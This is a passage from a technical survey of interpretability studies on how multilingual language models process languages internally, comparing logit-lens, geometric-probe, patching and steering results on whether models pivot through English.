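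They also interpret a typical score of 0.1 as meaning that each language dominates only about 10 percent of the words from other languages. That understates the mixing, because a probe that couldn't tell the nine languages apart would give each one 0.11. Adding up the published scores shows that a word's own language received an average probability of only about 0.13 to 0.24 in the middle layers. By this measure, the nine languages overlap almost completely there.

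Even so, the most probable component was the correct one for more than half of the words, so the correct component's lead must often have been small. The pattern of mistakes was also the opposite of what an English pivot would produce. In BLOOM's middle layers, the probe assigned 27 percent of English words to the Hindi component and 27 percent to the French one, but it assigned less than 3 percent of the words from any other language to the English component.

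Shani and Basirat examined words for which another language was over ten times as probable as the word's own. Most were punctuation marks or proper nouns. Between English and French, the nouns were mainly cognates and loanwords, such as "decade" and "club". For these words, a match with another language's component probably reflects similar spelling rather than translation.

Other methods give different results for BLOOM. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) shifts the average state of a text into another language's region and measures how closely it then resembles texts in that language. It found that English and Chinese were among the dominant languages in the largest BLOOM model. Shani and Basirat's probe could not have found Chinese to be dominant because Chinese was not one of their nine languages. In the Chinese test of *Lost in Multilinguality*, BLOOM's middle and upper layers decoded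 mainly to English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script. These studies differ in model size, texts and method, any of which could explain the contradiction.

### Comparing the probes on the same states

Bayazit and colleagues removed most of these differences by running the probes on the same prompts and layers. They used up to 12 models, which they describe as having 7 to 9 billion parameters, although their list also includes two much smaller versions of GPT-2. Their controlled tasks were the translation, repetition and cloze prompts from the earlier Llama-2 experiments, measured with the first-token score. For ordinary text, they used PUD sentences and INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages.

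The PUD tests covered 9 or 21 languages. Six more languages from related collections brought the total to 27. The INCLUDE test used 882 questions in ten languages other than English but kept English as a candidate language. The geometric probe was fitted on at most 100 texts per language and tested on other texts.

Each probe gives a distribution *q* over the candidate languages, and four measures summarise it:

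| Measure | Value for one prompt at one layer |
|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_\ell q(\ell)\log_2 q(\ell)$, which is high when the probability is spread over many languages |
| Dominance | $\max_\ell q(\ell)$, the probability of the leading language |
| Pivot rate | 1 if the leading language differs from the language of the task, otherwise 0 |
| Agreement | 1 if two probes have the same leading language, otherwise 0 |

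Averaging over prompts gives one value per layer. Dominance here means the probability of the most likely language, whereas Shani and Basirat's score tracks one language across texts in the other languages.

The pivot rate does not measure how far the leading language is ahead of the others. Suppose a probe assigns a French prompt probabilities of 0.40 for French, 0.35 for English and 0.25 for Spanish. Moving 0.06 from French to English would make this an English pivot, and it would count as much as a prompt with English at 0.99. For the comparison across training, Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted only pivots in which the leading language had a probability of at least 0.6.

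### Where the probes disagree

On the INCLUDE questions, the raw logit lens gave English more probability than the tuned lens or the geometric probe did, and those two gave more to the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the geometric probe was largest between 50 and 75 percent of the way through the layers. Among models, it was largest in those with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, where the raw lens still showed a lot of English and the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question.

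The raw lens also showed more English on these questions than on the translation prompts. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that English words remain accessible when the scoring isn't limited to known translations. The language identifier used for the open-ended readings may also contribute to the difference.

The controlled tasks, which used only the lenses, showed a similar difference between models. In translation, English stayed relatively probable in Llama-2, less so in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, an openly documented multilingual model. The target language's probability also rose earlier in Apertus. Repeating a word gave clearer readings than filling a gap in a sentence, where probability was spread across more languages.

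The geometric probe gave a different profile for each of four models on INCLUDE. Bayazit and colleagues used the scores in the accuracy column to rank models by multilingual ability.

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Dominance across layers | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Falls near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | To English and other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | High in almost every layer | Few confident pivots in the separate PUD test |
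| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Falls near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | A temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Low until a late rise | Almost all to languages other than English |

The raw lens results generally changed at later layers than the geometric probe results. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the low dominance in the early and middle layers as languages mixing, and the later recovery as states moving back into regions specific to one language. In OLMo-2, the languages seem to stay separate across all layers.

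Aya-23's temporary rise is the best support in these results for an English phase, because it comes from the probe that generally detects less English. But the profiles don't follow the models' ranking, since OLMo-2 ranks between Llama-2 and Aya-23 and its profile resembles neither.

The ranking is uncertain near the bottom. Llama-2 scored 27.7 percent, barely above the 26.2 percent for GPT-2, which has almost no multilingual ability. When Bayazit and colleagues measured how well the models predict multilingual text, Llama-2 did slightly better than Aya-23. This may be due more to Aya-23's instruction tuning (training on example instructions and answers) than to its multilingual ability, since the instruction-tuned versions of other models also predicted text worse than their base versions.

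### Changes during training

OLMo-2 and Apertus have public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten from each, at matching points between 210 billion and about 4 trillion training tokens. They used PUD sentences in 21 languages.

In OLMo-2, the geometric probe's dominance was high from the first checkpoint onward. The lens's dominance settled over the first 20 to 30 percent of training, and its confident pivots slowly became more common. Bayazit and colleagues take this to mean that a model trained mainly on English separates languages early but keeps an English bias in what its layers decode to.

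In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20 and 40 percent of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached around 0.9. The checkpoints are 420 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been sudden or spread over hundreds of billions of tokens.

The two probes seldom agreed on the leading language at any point in training, and agreed least in Apertus. In the late layers of the trained Apertus model, they often disagreed even though dominance was high. Disagreement would be less striking if both probes spread their probability thinly over 21 languages, because small errors could then easily change which language led.

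This would be easier to interpret if we knew which languages were confused with each other. If the geometric probe labels Portuguese text as Galician, the clusters for these closely related languages probably overlap. If it labels Portuguese as Thai, a fault in the probe is more likely. The summary measures count both cases as the same kind of pivot.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) also found abrupt changes during training. They measured the share of tokens that fit another language's component better than their own language's. In a 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the highest share in any layer rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

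### Instruction tuning, subject and number of languages

Bayazit and colleagues found only small differences between base and instruction-tuned versions, and no consistent shift towards English. They had expected instruction tuning to make the readings more English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text.

This may not hold for much smaller models. In the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, Holmström and colleagues found that the peak share of tokens closer to another language's component rose from 0.21 to 0.84 after instruction tuning. The change was modest in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which fits the results from Bayazit and colleagues.

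The subject of the text also made little difference. For a given model and probe, the curves had much the same shape for INCLUDE questions on science and technology, social science, and arts and humanities. Each combination of subject and language had at most 30 questions, so the test could have missed small effects. A longer candidate list had the clearest effect, which was to lower dominance.

### What the clusters may reflect

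Hidden states from French texts may cluster because the texts share a script, typical tokens or sometimes a topic, rather than because they are in French. The probe can use any of these features to tell French texts from others. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge this and point to similar results across subjects. Those results make topic an unlikely explanation, as does the use of PUD, where every language has the same sentences, but neither rules out script or tokenization.

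An analyst could test the effect of script by fitting the probe on Hindi in Devanagari and then applying it to the same kind of Hindi text in Latin letters. If the states moved to the English or Indonesian component, the probe would be tracking script more than language.

The geometric probe is also trained on states labelled with the language of the input, so it may detect that language regardless of how the model processes the text. If the probe assigns a high probability to French on a French text, this could mean that the state still contains traces of the French words while the model computes the answer in some other form.

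PCA can also remove the information the probe needs. Holmström and colleagues tested 21 models with the same 98 percent rule. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model except the smallest, just two directions covered 98 percent of the variance at the layers where the languages seemed to mix most. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten languages a state came from. At layers like these, the classifier did no better than chance when given only the directions PCA had kept, but was 96 to 99 percent accurate with the discarded ones.

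The languages in those layers were therefore easy to tell apart, but the probe had discarded the difference. The same loss may explain Shani and Basirat's nearly uniform probabilities for BLOOM. One possible cause of the loss is attention sinks, which have very large vectors. If one state in 25 is 50 times as long as the others, it contributes about 99 percent of the total squared length, so a few such states could determine which directions PCA keeps.

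The probe can also fail to detect mixing between languages. The hidden states of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, vary in thousands of directions, and almost every token fitted its own language's component best. The same was true of OPT, which was trained mostly on English. Yet when Holmström and colleagues looked at each state's five nearest neighbours in the full space, XGLM's languages were far more mixed than OPT's. XGLM was also much better at applying what it learned from English examples to other languages.

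Holmström and colleagues did not test any of the models that Bayazit and colleagues used, so the same failure may not occur in those models. If it does, it would mainly cast doubt on Bayazit and colleagues' finding that languages mix in the early layers of Llama-2 and Aya-23 and through much of Apertus. Low dominance could be an artefact if PCA keeps only two directions in those layers. The finding that the geometric probe favours the language of the question in later layers is more reliable, since the probe could hardly identify that language so well if PCA had removed the information. Reporting the number of directions kept at each layer would show where the problem occurs.

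The probe can make the opposite error, overconfidence, where PCA keeps many directions. Shani and Basirat allowed the directions to be correlated within a language, while Bayazit and colleagues used a diagonal covariance, which treats them as independent. Suppose 500 directions each make French 1.02 times as likely as English. Multiplied together, they favour French by about 20,000 to 1, which is far too confident if the directions partly repeat the same information. OLMo-2's high dominance could come partly from this effect, and a dominance of 0.9 may not mean the same thing for the geometric probe as for the lens.

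### Which probe is right

Bayazit and colleagues admit that, without a ground truth, we can't tell from the disagreement which probe is right. Each reading may correctly describe a different part of a hidden state, as in the "flower" example. Interventions can provide further evidence. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, for instance, the lens and activation patching mostly agreed on the layers where the English default and the target language appear.

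Bayazit and colleagues compared the geometric probe with the lens on ordinary text, where the input and the expected continuation are in the same language. A high probability for French could therefore reflect either the French the model has read or the French it is about to write. Running both probes on translation from French into Chinese would separate these possibilities. If the geometric probe gives French until the last few layers, it is mostly tracking the input. If it changes to Chinese before the lens does, the hidden state may already encode the target language while it still decodes to English words. If both probes show a clear English phase, it would be much harder to dismiss as an artefact of the unembedding matrix.

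## Testing by intervention whether the decoded language matters

The model might not use the English in a middle layer, even if every probe finds it there. Suppose the logit lens decodes a hidden state as "flower" because one number in the state raises that word's score, while the later layers compute 花 from a different number. Setting the first number to zero would remove "flower" from the lens's output, but the model would still answer 花. The English word would then be a by-product of training on mostly English text.

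To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state during a run and observe the answer. They can patch in a state from a donor prompt, or add a steering vector *v*, scaled by a strength γ:

$$\text{patching: } h^{(j)}_{\text{receiving}} \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{\text{donor}} \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v$$

If shifting a hidden state towards English changes the answer, the later layers respond to something in the new state. They may not normally depend on English, because a large enough shift can alter the output of a model that works without it. Showing dependence requires removing the English component and finding that the answer gets worse.

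### Changing the language without changing the concept

*Separating Tongue from Thought* uses patching to find out when the output language and the concept reach the end of a translation prompt. In one example, the donor prompt asks Llama-2-7B to translate German "Buch" ("book") into Italian, and the receiving prompt asks it to translate French "citron" ("lemon") into Chinese. Each prompt begins with five completed examples. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state after a single layer, let the model finish the receiving prompt, and repeated this for every layer with 200 pairs of prompts. The typical answer depended on the layer:

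| Patched layer | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (receiving prompt) | Chinese (receiving prompt) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (receiving prompt) | Italian (donor prompt) |
| 17–31 | libro | book (donor prompt) | Italian (donor prompt) |

Up to layer 11, the copied state makes no difference. From layer 12, it contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept, which the later layers still get from "citron" earlier in the receiving prompt. By about layer 17, the copied state supplies both the instruction and the concept.

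A control with meaningless donor prompts supports this account. These prompts had the same layout but paired random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching their states into layers 0 to 11 didn't reduce accuracy. In those layers, the last position seems to mark only where an answer should go.

The hidden state therefore encodes the choice of Italian well before the lens shows the target language, which in Llama-2 happens only near the final layer. This counts against a simple pivot account in which the model first produces an English answer and only then selects the output language.

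### Averaging a concept over several languages

Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent the concept separately from its language, or it might represent "Buch" as a specifically German concept and have a separate procedure for translating from German into Italian. To decide between them, the researchers averaged the states of the same concept in several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then averaging *k* of them leaves the concept intact:

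$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that no German-to-Italian or French-to-Chinese procedure can handle.

This time the researchers patched the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. With a single donor, the model translated the donor's concept into the receiving prompt's language, such as giving the Chinese word for "book". This worked when the patch began at any layer up to 15. When the researchers instead patched in an average of states for words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the correct Chinese answer became more likely than with one donor. This favours the view that the model represents concept and language separately.

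Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples didn't help, so the gain came from adding languages. One of the added languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which may account for part of the gain. A second experiment avoids this problem by having Llama-2-7B write English definitions of concepts from states averaged over donor prompts, none of which was in English. These definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or slightly closer.

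Averaging also improved translation in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-23-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues reported no English in the intermediate layers of the Qwen1.5 family. If they were right, the Qwen1.5 result means that a model can share concepts across languages without the lens showing English.

The averaging experiments are good evidence against a space specific to the input language, but they can't distinguish a language-neutral space from an English-centred one. If the model turned "Buch", "libro" and "книга" into English "book", averaging them would still give "book" and reduce noise. The test words also name simple, picturable things. The paper gives German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of concept it did not test.

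### Steering through the dominant language

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to similar hidden states, whatever their language, and that researchers can read and alter those states using the model's dominant language. The name comes from a theory that the human brain integrates meaning from different senses in a central hub.

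The researchers compared hidden states for 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs in Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM. Unrelated sentences can also have similar hidden states, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Translations had more similar hidden states than mismatched sentences did, mainly in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

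Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Wikipedia text. In Llama-3, the English translation of the next Chinese word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which they call Chinese-dominated, the intermediate layers leaned towards Chinese when the model processed English. BLOOM's middle layers mostly decoded to symbols with no clear meaning, but a text and its translation still produced similar hidden states. A shared representation therefore doesn't have to decode to any particular language.

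To test whether the shared space affects the output, Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. They subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at the same layer while the model continued a text. For negative steering they reversed the sign. They compared this with vectors from the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" or the Chinese words 好 and 坏. A classifier then scored the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text:

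| Model and text | No steering | Negative, own language | Negative, English | Positive, own language | Positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

Wu and colleagues overstate these results when they call cross-lingual steering consistently successful. In Llama-3, the English vectors changed the score by 0.001 to 0.017, less than the standard deviation across the ten runs of each condition. Positive steering with English had almost no effect on Chinese text in either model. The clearest effect of English steering is the drop from 0.144 to 0.097 in Llama-2's Spanish text. The large rise to 0.359 with Chinese words is unreliable. The text in that condition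 was far less fluent on average, probably because one or two runs collapsed.

Their experiments with arithmetic and code produced much larger effects. After the prefix "4=1+", they pushed the model from 3 towards 2 with a vector derived from the English words "three" and "two". At the best intervention strength, over 90 percent of the sums contained the smaller number followed by a correction, as in "4=1+2+1". The model therefore used the changed number in its calculation instead of just printing it.

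The code experiment changes the model's hidden state using directions taken from the lens itself. Python's `range` function can take only an end point or both a start and an end. Wu and colleagues subtracted the unembedding row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to Llama-2's hidden state after the opening bracket. At the best strength, this added an explicit starting point to 67 percent of 159 calls. So the model can respond to a direction that the lens decodes as an English word, even when it is writing code, but the experiment doesn't show that Llama-2 relies on that direction without the intervention.

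### Do English vectors steer better?

Schut and colleagues reported that English steering vectors worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They tested this in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin with the four models from their lens study. For each of 72 words, their dataset has ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts in each language.

Schut and colleagues built a topic vector for a word such as "animal" by contrasting the model's hidden states for sentences about the topic with those for other sentences. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the word and wasn't incoherent or repetitive. The English topic vectors generally had the highest success rates in all four models. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should steer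 equally well if the model's representation space is universal, so they take the result as evidence that the space is English-centred.

This only follows if the vectors are equally accurate. A topic vector is an estimate from ten sentences, each of which also adds unrelated features of its own. Suppose the true topic direction has length 1 and is the same in every language, and each sentence adds independent random variation of length σ. The expected cosine between the estimated vector and the true direction is then roughly

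$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

for *n* sentences. If σ is 2 in English and 4 in Dutch, ten sentences give a cosine of about 0.85 for English and 0.62 for Dutch. The English vector would steer better even though the concept is fully shared. Forty Dutch sentences would close the gap.

English is probably less noisy. The models have seen far more English text, and English words split into fewer tokens, so the concept is more likely to be in the same place each time. The English example sentences may also be better. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and Schut and colleagues cite a Dutch one about a bouquet of "live roses" as unnatural. Native speakers reviewed and corrected the data, which should have reduced this problem.

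More sentences in one language may not be enough, because errors shared by all Dutch sentences won't average out. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, averaging over languages helped, while averaging over contexts in one language pair didn't. One could therefore average the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors and compare the result with the English vector. If the average steered as well as the English vector, the English vector would probably just be a cleaner estimate of a shared direction. If the English vector still steered better, the case for an English-centred space would be stronger.

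The sentiment experiments don't show the same advantage for English. In six of the eight comparisons in the table above, the vector from the text's own language moved the score further in the intended direction than the English vector did, although one of the six is the case with broken fluency. Schut and colleagues nevertheless cite Wu and colleagues as finding English equal to or slightly better than the text's own language. The two studies use different models, steering strengths and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

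Schut and colleagues also found that topic vectors from different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, particularly in the early middle layers. Adding a language vector made them even more similar. These results are at least as consistent with a shared concept plus a language component as with a concept stored in English.

### Mixing two languages in one state

If a state really consists of a concept part and a language part, one should be able to blend two languages without losing the concept. Schut and colleagues tried this with questions about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. For the capital of Canada, the blended state would be

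$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}} = z_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{English}}$$

The state comes from the English question at α = 0, from the Dutch one at α = 1, and from both equally at α = 0.5. The Ottawa part keeps its full weight at every α.

Accuracy with blended states was generally between that of the two languages, so mixing did no particular damage. This is evidence that the model shares facts across languages rather than storing them separately for each one. Schut and colleagues also damaged the country name and restored one state at a time to trace which layers held the facts. They found similar layers in every language.

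The task makes the result less informative than it looks, because many capitals have the same name in several of the languages. "Ottawa", for example, is spelled the same in English and Dutch, so any mixture of the two correct answers points to the same token. Cities whose names differ between languages, such as Vienna ("Wien" in German), are a better test.

Mixed states more often produced English answers. In the example plotted for German and English, Llama-3.1-70B was most likely to answer in English. Schut and colleagues see this as further support for an English-centred space. The preference for English could also come from the last layers, if the model is more confident when it writes English. Repeating the experiment with German and French would help, since an English answer there couldn't come from either of the mixed states.

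### Four kinds of donor

A patch replaces the whole state, so it can be unclear which part of the donor changed the answer. Qian and Scherrer compared four donors to address this. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B may translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They changed the last token's state in the bad run, at a single layer each time, and let the model write the translation.

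| Donor | Where it comes from | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Good run on the same sentence | Correct content and the good run's language |
| Shuffled | Good run on a different sentence | Wrong content and the good run's language |
| Mean | Average of all good runs, rescaled to a typical length | The good run's language and general task information |
| Mean difference | Average good run minus average bad run, added to the existing state | A shift between the two conditions, with the sentence's own state left in place |

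The content of the donor sentence matters if the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, but not if all four have the same effect.

### An English switch, then content, then a specific language

For six pairs of directions in which the good run produced English, Qian and Scherrer scored the patched output against an English reference using chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Patching before layer 15 raised the score by less than 2 points. The gain was between 5.8 and 8.0 points at layer 15, and between 28.5 and 31.8 at layer 16 with every donor. Matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16, so the switch to English did not depend on the particular sentence. In the best layer for each pair, 68 to 94 percent of the outputs were in English.

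Content first mattered clearly at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer measured this in seven pairs where both runs had the same target language, so that a patch could improve only the content. The matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. The matched donor already led by 0.43 points at layer 16, so a little content may arrive with the language.

More than half of the sentences in that test were translations from Kashmiri, which the model handles poorly. A separate reading test makes it less likely that the use of Kashmiri produced the result. It used multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With matched donors, accuracy in the second language rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near the 25 percent expected by chance. But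 each answer was a letter from A to D, so the patch may have transferred the chosen letter instead of an understanding of the passage.

Copying states usually switched the output to languages other than English only from later layers, 22 to 24, and did so less often. Copying a state from a run that produced Chinese into one that should produce Khmer gave Chinese in at most 44 percent of cases. For closely related languages, the effect began at layer 24. Swedish replaced Norwegian Nynorsk in at most 12 percent of 148 cases (about 18 sentences), and Russian replaced Ukrainian in at most 8 percent of 151 (about 12 sentences). Because these counts are so small, the layer where this last stage begins is much less certain than for the first two stages.

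The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the English switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled at the content layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The separation is clearest in Gemma. In Llama, English rises gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small but statistically significant advantage at layer 13. The two stages are only one layer apart in every model, so their order is more convincing as a pattern repeated across models than as a sharp boundary in any one model.

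### Decodable but not effective

Qian and Scherrer also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable property. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, the 50 highest-ranked features captured 91 to 95 percent of the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk or between Russian and Ukrainian. Although the languages were easy to tell apart at those layers, adding or removing the selected language features there almost never changed the output language.

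The switch to English showed the opposite pattern. Copying or shifting the whole state made the model write English, but intervening on only the selected features left English at 0 to 5 percent of outputs, the same as without intervention. Looking only at readable features would have revealed a language signal in the late layers but missed the more effective one at layer 16. This result comes mainly from Gemma, because the autoencoders for the other two models reproduced the hidden states so poorly that a failed intervention there is weak evidence.

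### Does the lens show the same English?

Qian and Scherrer call the early switch an English default. They support this with logit-lens readings for English to Nynorsk, in which English function words peak at layer 22 and then fade. Characters that distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish separate only from layer 24 onward. The broad sequence, English and then the specific target language, agrees with the patching results.

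Patching and the lens agree less well on timing. Patching at layer 16 already switches many outputs to English, but in the Nynorsk run the lens still gives English function words hardly any probability at that layer. Their probability peaks five layers after content becomes available. The total for all Latin-script tokens rises earlier, from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.81 at layer 17, but that total also includes Nynorsk. The claim that English comes before content therefore rests on the patching results alone.

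The two methods also measure different things. A patch can change the output only if the donor state differs from the one it replaces, so patching cannot detect an English default that is the same in every prompt. At layer 16, the experiment detects a difference between prompts that ask for English and prompts that ask for another language. The idea that Gemma leans towards English even when asked for Nynorsk comes from the lens, but the source sentence in that test was English, so the English function words could have come from it. Lens readings for translation from Chinese into Nynorsk, one of the directions in the patching experiment, would remove this ambiguity.

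### Reconciling the two orders

In both patching studies, a language signal reaches the last position before the content does. Their results seem to differ on when the specific target language is determined. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, the state already specifies Italian before the concept arrives. In Qian and Scherrer's account, a specific language other than English is determined only several layers after the content.

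The choice of languages may explain much of this. In Qian and Scherrer's results, the early group contains the pairs whose donor outputs were in widely used languages with Latin script, including one with German. The later group consists of languages in other scripts and close relatives such as Swedish and Nynorsk. Italian would probably belong to the early group. Swapping the roles in the Llama-2 experiment, so that the donor prompts elicit Chinese and the receiving prompts elicit Italian, would test this. If the output language switched to Chinese only after the concept had transferred, the two studies would be consistent.

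The tasks also differ. The Llama-2 experiment measures only the first token of a single word, so a brief push towards Italian is enough to change the result. Qian and Scherrer patch the state only while the model generates its first token, then let it write a whole sentence. The unpatched part of the prompt still names the requested language and gives five examples in that language, so a model pushed briefly towards Swedish can recover and continue in Nynorsk.

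*Separating Tongue from Thought* also found a smaller gap between language and content in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 than in Llama-2, which is consistent with the gap of one layer in Qian and Scherrer's newer models. But the same paper notes that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for language and content when models recalled facts, so neither study gives an order that holds for all multilingual processing.

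### What patching one position can miss

When a patch at the last token fails, the information may be somewhere else. Attention gives every later layer renewed access to the language name, the examples and the source sentence, so the weak results for Swedish and Nynorsk don't show that Gemma has no effective signal for choosing between them. The signal may be spread over several positions, or the later layers may restore it after the patch.

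A successful patch shows that the information is available at that position by that layer, but another position may have computed it much earlier. In the Llama-2 experiment, the concept reaches the last token at about layer 17, while patches at the word itself work from the first layer. Patching several positions and layers together can test for this kind of movement, but replacing more of them makes it harder to tell which part mattered.

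None of these four studies removes the English component from an ordinary translation between two other languages and checks whether the translation gets worse. Even that experiment would be hard to interpret, because if "flower" is only the lens's label for a language-neutral concept, deleting the "flower" direction could damage the concept too.

One way around this is to use words that English doesn't distinguish. French "savoir" and "connaître" both mean "to know", and German has a similar distinction between "wissen" and "kennen". One could have the model translate each French verb into German, find the layers where the lens shows "know", and swap the last-token states between the two prompts at those layers. If the German verb changes with the swap, the states still hold a distinction that the English word lacks, so the model can't be passing along only the word "know".

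## Explaining and repairing errors in non-English answers

Many models answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language. Researchers have used the logit lens to find out where such answers go wrong, and in three studies they also changed the model's processing to try to correct the errors.

A failed answer in Hungarian, for example, can have three causes:

- The model never finds the answer.
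- The model finds the answer in English or another language but fails to express it in Hungarian.
- The model gives the right answer in the wrong language.

Suppose someone asks three models, in Hungarian, for the capital of Austria. The correct answer is "Bécs", the Hungarian name for Vienna. This table uses invented probabilities to illustrate what the lens might show for each failure:

| Failure | Middle layer | Late layer | Last layer |
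|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the answer | Graz 0.35, Vienna 0.02 | Graz 0.60, Bécs 0.01 | Graz 0.85 |
| Fails to express it | Vienna 0.60, Graz 0.05 | Vienna 0.30, Graz 0.25, Bécs 0.10 | Graz 0.70, Bécs 0.15 |
| Uses the wrong language | Vienna 0.60, Graz 0.05 | Vienna 0.70, Bécs 0.10 | Vienna 0.85 |

The wrong-language error is obvious from the answer alone. The other two models both answer "Graz", so they are harder to tell apart. The simplest test is to ask them the same question in English. If a model still answers "Graz", it probably hasn't learned that Vienna is the capital. If it answers "Vienna", it may have misinterpreted the Hungarian question and never retrieved the answer. In principle, the lens can show whether it retrieved "Vienna" when asked in Hungarian.

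"Vienna" could also appear in the middle layers just because the question mentions Austria. A useful control is to ask in which Austrian city Mozart was born, since the answer is Salzburg. If "Vienna" is as probable in the middle layers for that question, its appearance for the original question doesn't show that the model has found the capital.

### Words the model understands but can't translate

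In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that many errors in less common languages occur because the model finds the answer but can't express it in those languages. They asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. The words were evenly divided among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

They decoded the last ten layers and checked whether any layer before the final one gave a correct translation in any language except the source language. The share of errors that they attribute to translation is

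$$\frac{\text{words correct in an earlier layer} - \text{words correct in the final answer}}{\text{words wrong in the final answer}}$$

If an earlier layer is correct for 300 of the 400 words and the final answer for 140, the share is 160/260, or 62 percent. These are the averages over all target languages:

| Source language | Aya: correct in an earlier layer | Aya: errors due to translation | Llama: errors due to translation |
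|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya doesn't support Telugu and usually fails to find the meaning of a Telugu word. For Spanish and Hindi words, the main problem is expressing the meaning in the target language, especially when that language has little training data. This problem accounted for 91.1 percent of Llama's errors when translating from Spanish into Marathi. Only 30.7 percent of the correct answers read from earlier layers were in English for Aya, and 48.5 percent for Llama, so checking only for English would have missed many of them.

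The scoring probably exaggerates the share, because an earlier reading can match by accident in any of nine layers and dozens of languages. Accidental matches are more likely between related languages. For example, "mano" means "hand" in both Spanish and Italian, so a layer that merely repeats the Spanish input counts as a correct translation into Italian. Telugu has its own script and should be much less affected, so Llama's 52.1 percent is the safest of these estimates. The final answers also had to match lists from Google Translate. Bafna and colleagues inspected the lists by hand, but any valid Marathi synonym missing from them would have counted as a translation failure.

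This evidence is observational, since the study changes nothing inside the models. Asking each model to translate the words into English as well would reveal much of the same fault. However, the lens readings suggest that this simpler test would overestimate what the model finds when the target is another language. With Spanish words, Aya's earlier layers were correct 32.9 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

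In a small check on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the meaning about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but expressed it correctly more often. A large share of its errors still came from translation.

### Facts that get lost in the last layers

*Lost in Multilinguality* applies a similar analysis to factual questions. The researchers built a 17-language set of 2,619 facts, such as capitals, official languages and manufacturers. They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of these languages and the smallest BLOOM model in 7. They scored complete answers because different answers can begin with the same token, as the Chinese names for South America and Antarctica do.

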